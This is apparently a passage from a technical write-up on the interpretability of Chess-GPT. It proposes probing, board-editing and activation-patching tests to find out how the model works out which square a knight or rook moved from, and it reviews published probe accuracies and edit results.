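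The drop should be uneven. Pawn captures, castling and a side's first knight move should remain easy in random games, because simple rules always hold for them. The drop should be largest for later knight moves and many rook moves. If the model instead works out the board first, errors should increase with the number of earlier origin squares it has to determine in sequence.

A model that relies on local rules should also differ in accuracy between mirror-image cases. If White loses a move by playing 1.e3 e5 2.e4, the position is the same as after 1.e4 e5, but with Black to move. Black can then play White's usual opening moves with the ranks reversed. A rook move from f8 to e8 in this game is as easy to work out from the board as one from f1 to e1 in the usual game. The model might still do worse on one of these moves because it learned them from different numbers of games.

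A model that works out which piece moved from the board position could also perform unevenly if its training games included too few examples of one case. The comparison should therefore use pairs of origin and destination squares that are common in those games, and place them in openings that are common for one player but rare for the other. The unfamiliar opening should make little difference if the model can update the board for both pairs, but the gap should remain if it relies on rules tied to particular openings.

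## What has been measured in trained models, and what would tell the explanations apart?

The published measurements of Chess-GPT cover its board as a whole. They show that the model keeps an accurate board and uses it to choose moves, but they don't show how often it picks the right knight for a move like "Ne2". A few specially chosen games would test this directly and help show which circuit the model uses.

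### How accurate the board is

Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others. At the best layer, the probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. On untrained models of the same two designs, the probes were about 75% accurate.

A probe can get 75% from an untrained model because many squares are easy to predict. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so knowing how far the text has got is almost enough to guess the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that the first-layer sparse autoencoder's score for reconstructing the board rose from 0.01 to 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were included. Leaving out those pieces and the empty squares lowered the linear probes' score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so Chess-GPT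 does track pieces that have moved.

Even with 99.6% of squares right, many positions could contain a mistake. If mistakes on different squares were independent, the probability of getting all 64 right would be

$$0.996^{64}\approx 0.77$$

For the 8-layer model, it would be about 0.56.

Choosing the wrong piece makes two squares wrong, so errors on individual squares aren't independent. In the game where White's c3 knight is pinned and 5.Ne2 comes from g1, a reader who moves the c3 knight instead will have an empty c3 and a knight on g1. The other 62 squares can still be right, for a per-square accuracy of 96.9%.

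An error rate of 0.4% means an average of 0.256 wrong squares per position. If all of these came from choosing the wrong knight or rook, with each wrong choice making two squares wrong, 12.8% of positions would contain such a pair. The same error rate could come from different rates of wrong choices, depending on how long each pair lasted. The model would choose wrongly on about 2% of knight and rook moves if each pair lasted 20 half-moves, and on about 20% if each lasted only two.

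Probes are most accurate after layer 6 in the 8-layer model, but don't reach similar accuracy until layer 12 in the 16-layer model. The deeper model could presumably compute the board by about layer 6 too, but it seems to spread the work over more layers. The layer where the board becomes readable is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the calculation needs, and it is safer to compare layers within one model than across models.

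### Scores for each type of piece

Karvonen also gives F1 scores by piece type, using layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one. In the table, "own" pieces belong to the player about to move.

| Piece | 8 layers, own | 8 layers, opponent's | 16 layers, own | 16 layers, opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
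| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 |

In the 8-layer model, rooks have the lowest score on both sides, as expected if their origins are the hardest to find. But in the 16-layer model, the opponent's king has the lowest score, and a king's origin is among the easiest to find, so something besides the difficulty of finding origins must affect the scores. The cause may be that the opponent has just moved, which leaves the model less text in which to finish updating that side's pieces.

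Comparing the two models doesn't show which explanation is right either. The larger model's scores for the opponent's rooks and knights fall about half as far short of perfect, as we might expect if extra layers helped with difficult origin squares. But it improves even more on the opponent's bishops, whose origin squares don't depend on blockers or pins.

These scores also give a rook that has never left its corner the same weight as one that has just moved. A score for how well a model identifies which piece moved would use only positions right after a knight or rook move that at least two pieces appeared able to make.

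Linear probes detect pins less well than they read the board in Chess-GPT. In *Measuring Progress*, probes on the model's sixth layer scored 0.98 for the board, 0.67 for whether there was a pin, and 0.72 for whether any available move would need a disambiguator. On an untrained model, the pin and disambiguator probes scored 0.00 and 0.13, so training taught the model something about both.

If the model kept a clear record of each pinned piece, a linear probe could add up these records and detect any pin. The score of 0.67 is therefore some evidence that the model keeps no such record just before White's move, where the researchers read the vectors. A model that checks for pins only when it reads the "2" of "Ne2" might not keep the result until that point.

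### Editing the board

Karvonen's edits show that the model also uses this board. Deleting a piece from it raised the share of moves that were legal without that piece from about 41% to over 90%. The share that were legal on the real board fell from nearly 100% to 85.4% in the 16-layer model and 81.8% in the 8-layer one, because the edited models sometimes moved another piece onto the square they now treated as empty. This drop is the more useful result for origin squares, since it shows that the model acts on whether a square is empty.

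In Karvonen's example, the edit that deleted a pawn from c2 also made the other pawns less distinct. Some of the remaining illegal moves came from edits that were too strong or too weak. When he tried a range of strengths for each position, he could find one that gave legal moves about 98% of the time.

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model:

| Layer edited | Moves legal without the deleted piece |
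|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer did little better than the 41.0% with no edit, probably because the model had already mostly chosen a move by then. Editing the first two layers did worse than no edit. The model has hardly begun to represent the board there, so the edit probably disrupted other information without removing the piece.

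Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found much the same in a 12-layer model. On average, editing raised the total probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without the deleted piece from 41.0% to 88.8%. Random changes of the same size left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depended on the direction of the edit. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely raised the probability above 41.0%.

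This model reads UCI, so it never has to work out which square a piece came from, but one edit made to it could be adapted to study that problem. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues edited four squares at once, so that Black's pawns stood as they would after 1.e4 e5. After the edit, the model gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to moving the one on e4. Researchers could use a similar edit after "Ne2" to put the remaining knight on g1 instead of c3, and check whether the model's later moves changed to match.

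Davis and colleagues also found that when different sequences of moves led to the same position, the model's vectors were more alike than vectors from unrelated positions, by 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in early layers and by more than 5 in some of the deepest. Part of the similarity may come from the text, because games that reach the same position often share many moves and have the same length. Still, the increase with depth suggests that later layers depend more on the position and less on how the players reached it. All three candidate circuits could produce this pattern, since each ends with a representation of the board.

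### Asking a model to write out the position

Another test is to have a model read a game and write out the final position. Researchers usually ask for the answer in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes a position in one line of text.

A 2023 comparison tested both move notations on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained further on chess games and writing about chess. For long games, the model's output was 95.4% similar to the correct FEN when the moves were in PGN and 85.7% similar when they were in UCI. The difference was much smaller for short games, at 96.7% for PGN and 95.1% for UCI.

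This is the opposite of what one would expect if hidden origins were the main difficulty. But the model's further training included annotated games in PGN, so it may have known that notation better. Text similarity also stays high when an answer wrongly leaves a moved piece on its original square. In FEN, White's first rank is "RNBQKB1R" when the g1 knight has left and "RNBQKBNR" when it hasn't. Leaving the knight there by mistake changes one character in a line of about 60, so the answer would still be about 98% similar.

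Walker and Lyons describe two later tests of general language models that avoid this problem. Cooper's PGN-to-FEN benchmark (2025) requires the exact position, so one leftover knight makes the answer wrong. A test by Harang and colleagues (2025) compares the legal moves in the model's position with those in the real one, which would catch a leftover knight if it could move or blocked another piece. Neither test separates mistakes about origins from other mistakes.

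### Two games that end in "Ne2"

To learn about origins, researchers need games in which the same written move comes from different squares. This pair is an example:

1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2

1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 d5 4.Nc3 Be7 5.e3 O-O 6.Ne2

In the first game, the knight comes from g1, because the c3 knight is pinned. In the second, the knight that started on g1 has gone to f3 and can't reach e2, so the knight on c3 moves.

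A simple last-arrival lookup would choose c3 in both games, giving it 98% of the attention with the scores from the earlier worked example. A model with the local rule "an early Ne2 empties g1" would be right in the first game, but in the second it would wrongly leave a knight on c3. Board-first resolution should get both games right.

The first game follows a well-known opening, so a model might have memorised that 5.Ne2 comes from g1. It might also have learned that Ne2 can't come from g1 if White has already played Nf3 from there. A convincing test would therefore use many such pairs, with rarely played openings and pins on other squares. The two texts in each pair should also be the same length. Here, having White play 5.Bd3 d5 6.Ne2 in the first game would make the lengths equal.

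Researchers could measure the result without probes by looking at what the model expects next. Suppose Black answers 5.Ne2 with 5...d5 and the researchers add "6.N" to force a knight move. White's only legal knight moves are Nf4, Ng1 and Ng3, so the next character must be "f" or "g". Probability on any other character points to a specific mistake:

| Character after "6.N" | Move it could begin | Mistake it points to |
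|---|---|---|
| h | Nh3 | there is still a knight on g1 |
| c | Nc3 | c3 is empty |
| a, b, e or x | Na4, Nb1, Nb5, Ne4 or Nxd5 | the c3 knight isn't pinned |

In the second game, Black could play 6...b6. If the model then gives much probability to "a", "b" or "x" after "7.N", it probably still represents a knight on c3, since neither of White's actual knights has a move that continues with one of those characters.

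The probabilities may be small even when the model's representation of the board is wrong, because the model also predicts whether a person would play the move. The probability of "h" after "6.N" should therefore be compared with its probability in similar positions where a knight is on g1. Probes on g1 and c3 would provide a separate check.

### Changing only the first move

The pin in the first game depends on White's first move. If White plays 1.a4 instead of 1.d4 and the other moves stay the same, the pawn stays on d2 and blocks the bishop's line to the king, so the c3 knight is free to move.

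This gives a simple test of whether the model recognises the pin. The two games differ by one character in White's first move, and that changes which character can legally follow "5.Ne". In the 1.d4 game, only "2" is legal, because the pinned c3 knight can't go to e4. In the 1.a4 game, only "4" is legal, because either knight could go to e2, so a move there would need an extra letter.

A model could pass this test without using pins to find origins. It might work out which pieces can move when choosing its own move, but use a simpler method to update the board. Activation patching could help test this. Researchers replace an internal vector with one from another input and see whether the output changes. The 1.d4 and 1.a4 texts differ by only one character, so their tokens line up exactly.

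Researchers could run the model on both games and copy the vectors from the first move of the 1.a4 game into the 1.d4 game. If the model had used the pin to find the origin of 5.Ne2, this should weaken its prediction that g1 was empty. A simple lookup would still give c3, and a rule based only on "Ne2" coming after "Bb4" would still give g1. Repeating the copy at each layer would show the layer after which later tokens no longer depend on the first-move vectors.

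The change from d4 to a4 also affects White's centre and makes the opening unusual. A game beginning 1.d3 would be a useful control, because it also leaves d2 empty and the knight pinned. If copying vectors from the 1.d3 game had just as much effect, the pin probably wouldn't be the cause.

Whole vectors contain a lot besides the fact a researcher wants to change. In one test, Davis and colleagues added the model's own vector from six tokens later in the same game to the original vector. The model then gave only 62.0% of its probability to moves that were legal in the later position, and 55.0% to moves that were legal in the original one. Patching replaces the original vector instead of adding to it, but the result is still a good reason to use texts that differ as little as possible.

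### Deleted and unnecessary letters

In the 1.a4 game, White can play either 5.Nge2 or 5.Nce2. Deleting the extra letter turns both into "5.Ne2", which doesn't show which knight moved. There is then no correct answer, but the explanations predict different results. The lookup would choose the knight on c3, while a rule based on common play would choose the one on g1. Under board-first resolution, the model would remove neither knight if its neurons take account of rival knights, and both if they don't.

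This gives the model false information, as deleting the "+" after a check does. It therefore shows how the model handles incorrectly written moves, which may differ from how it handles correct ones. The same text with 1.d4 is correct, so researchers should compare the two.

They could also add a letter where none is needed. Writing "5.Nge2" in the 1.d4 game identifies the g1 knight, which should correct the lookup's mistake. But the "g" also wrongly implies that the c3 knight could have moved to e2. If Chess-GPT then treats the c3 knight as free to move, it should become more likely to write "a", "b", "e" or "x" after "6.N", the characters that begin moves by that pinned knight.

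### The same move three times

The pinned-knight game can be extended to test longer chains of origins:

1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2 d5 6.Ng3 h5 7.Bd3 h4 8.Ne2 b6 9.Ng1 Bb7 10.Ne2

White plays "Ne2" on moves 5, 8 and 10, from g1, g3 and g1 respectively. The c3 knight is pinned throughout. Ruling out g1 on move 8 depends on knowing where the knight started on move 5, and ruling out g3 on move 10 depends on knowing where it started on move 8. The three chains have lengths of 2, 3 and 4.

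Under board-first resolution, each of these origins should become readable one layer later than the one before. A model that uses missing letters could avoid the delay on moves 8 and 10, so the first "Ne2" would take longest.

The lookup would be wrong on move 5 and right on the other two, where it would put about 94% of its attention on the correct square. A rule that Ne2 empties g1 would fail only on move 8. Each circuit would therefore produce a different pattern of mistakes, even though the written move is always the same.

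A control game should have as many knight moves but no long chain. Each side could repeatedly move one knight out and back, with White playing Nf3 and Ng1 and Black playing Nf6 and Ng8. Each destination would then be a knight's move from only one square that the side's knights have occupied. If the model also made mistakes in this game, the cause would probably be the unusual text or the number of moves rather than the length of the chain.

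### Random legal games

Testing Chess-GPT on random games would show how much it relies on familiar play, but the moves it makes in them can be misleading. When Karvonen had his models play Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the 8-layer model's from 49.6% to 15.7%.

The models may still have been tracking the board. They may have played badly partly because random moves look like the moves of weak players, whom they had learned to imitate. A probe for player strength classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, and when Karvonen added a vector associated with high skill, the scores recovered to 43.2% and 31.3%.

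An origin test on random games should therefore measure which square the model treats as empty, not how well it plays. Walker and Lyons have made their random games public, and a program could easily rewrite them in SAN. Researchers could then check how errors vary with the number of earlier moves by the same type of piece, the length of the chain and how often the move comes from that square in human games. These three usually increase or decrease together in ordinary games, so researchers should choose test games in which they vary independently.

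### The order in which facts become readable

Probes could also show whether the old board becomes readable before the origin, as board-first resolution predicts, or after it, as the lookup allows. Local rules allow any order, because evidence that a square has emptied can build up over several layers.

An ordinary move changes only two squares, so overall accuracy would hardly distinguish the old board from the new one. For 5.Ne2, researchers would need to check g1 and e2, and also c3 to see whether the model had removed the wrong knight.

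A probe for the origin square could learn that the knight in "Ne2" usually comes from g1, even if the model hasn't computed this. Testing the probe on pairs of games where the same written move starts from different squares would reveal this, as would training the same probe on an untrained model. The same measurements could test Mei's proposed algorithm for how a PGN-trained model computes its board, if the algorithm predicts when the origin appears.

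The table gives the expected results for the simple version of each circuit.

| Test | Last-arrival lookup | Board-first resolution | Local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired games (true origins g1 and c3) | c3 and c3 | g1 and c3 | g1 and g1 |
| "Ne2" three times (true origins g1, g3 and g1) | c3, g3 and g1 | g1, g3 and g1 | g1 each time |
| 1.a4 game with the letter deleted | c3 empties | both knights stay, or both disappear | g1 empties |
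| Unnecessary "g" in the 1.d4 game | corrects the mistake | origin was already right | origin was already right |
| Vectors copied from the 1.a4 game | still c3 | less certain of g1 | still g1 |
| Random legal games | more errors after many moves by the same type of piece | more errors with longer chains | more errors on rare moves |
| Order of readable facts | origin before most of the old board | old board, origin, new board | no fixed order |

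A trained model could also combine these methods, for example by using local rules for common moves and checking the board for others. Its results might then match different columns for different types of move.

### When an edit or a head is misleading

An edit can change a model's output without showing that the model uses the fact in question. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes this problem in the chess transformer whose vectors let a linear probe detect pins. Shifting those vectors along the pin direction changed the model's predictions of who was winning.

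But the researchers also tested a control, a direction for the broader fact that a king and an opposing rook, bishop or queen were in line. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, yet a change of the same size along it had a larger effect. The model's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its predictions did. The pin direction therefore has some effect on the output, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to decide which moves are possible.

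The probe also worked best at a different layer from the one where edits had the most effect. The gap is smaller in Karvonen's 8-layer model, where the board is most readable at layer 6 but a single edit works best at layer 5. To find where Chess-GPT works out an origin, researchers would therefore need to edit several layers, not just the one with the best probe.

Attention heads can be misleading too. In Maia-3, the small version of Chessformer, researchers found a head in layer 5 that seemed to detect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Removing it lowered the model's score for the forking move by an average of 2.78 over 100 examples, which cut the odds of the move to about a sixteenth. Removing any other head in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14.

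But every example involved a knight. When the researchers tested forks by pawns, removing the head changed the score by only 0.10, and in the opposite direction. Further tests showed that the head supports good knight moves in general, especially those that create a real threat, and suppresses aimless ones.

A head in Chess-GPT could be misread just as easily. Suppose it attends from "Ne2" to an earlier "Nc3" in games where the c3 knight moved. It might be finding the knight's origin square, or it might be attending to the latest move by any white knight. Testing it on 7.Nb5 in the earlier lookup example would help distinguish the two, because the moving knight came from c3 but the other knight had moved more recently. The first of the paired games would also help, since the c3 knight is the latest to have moved but can't go to e2.
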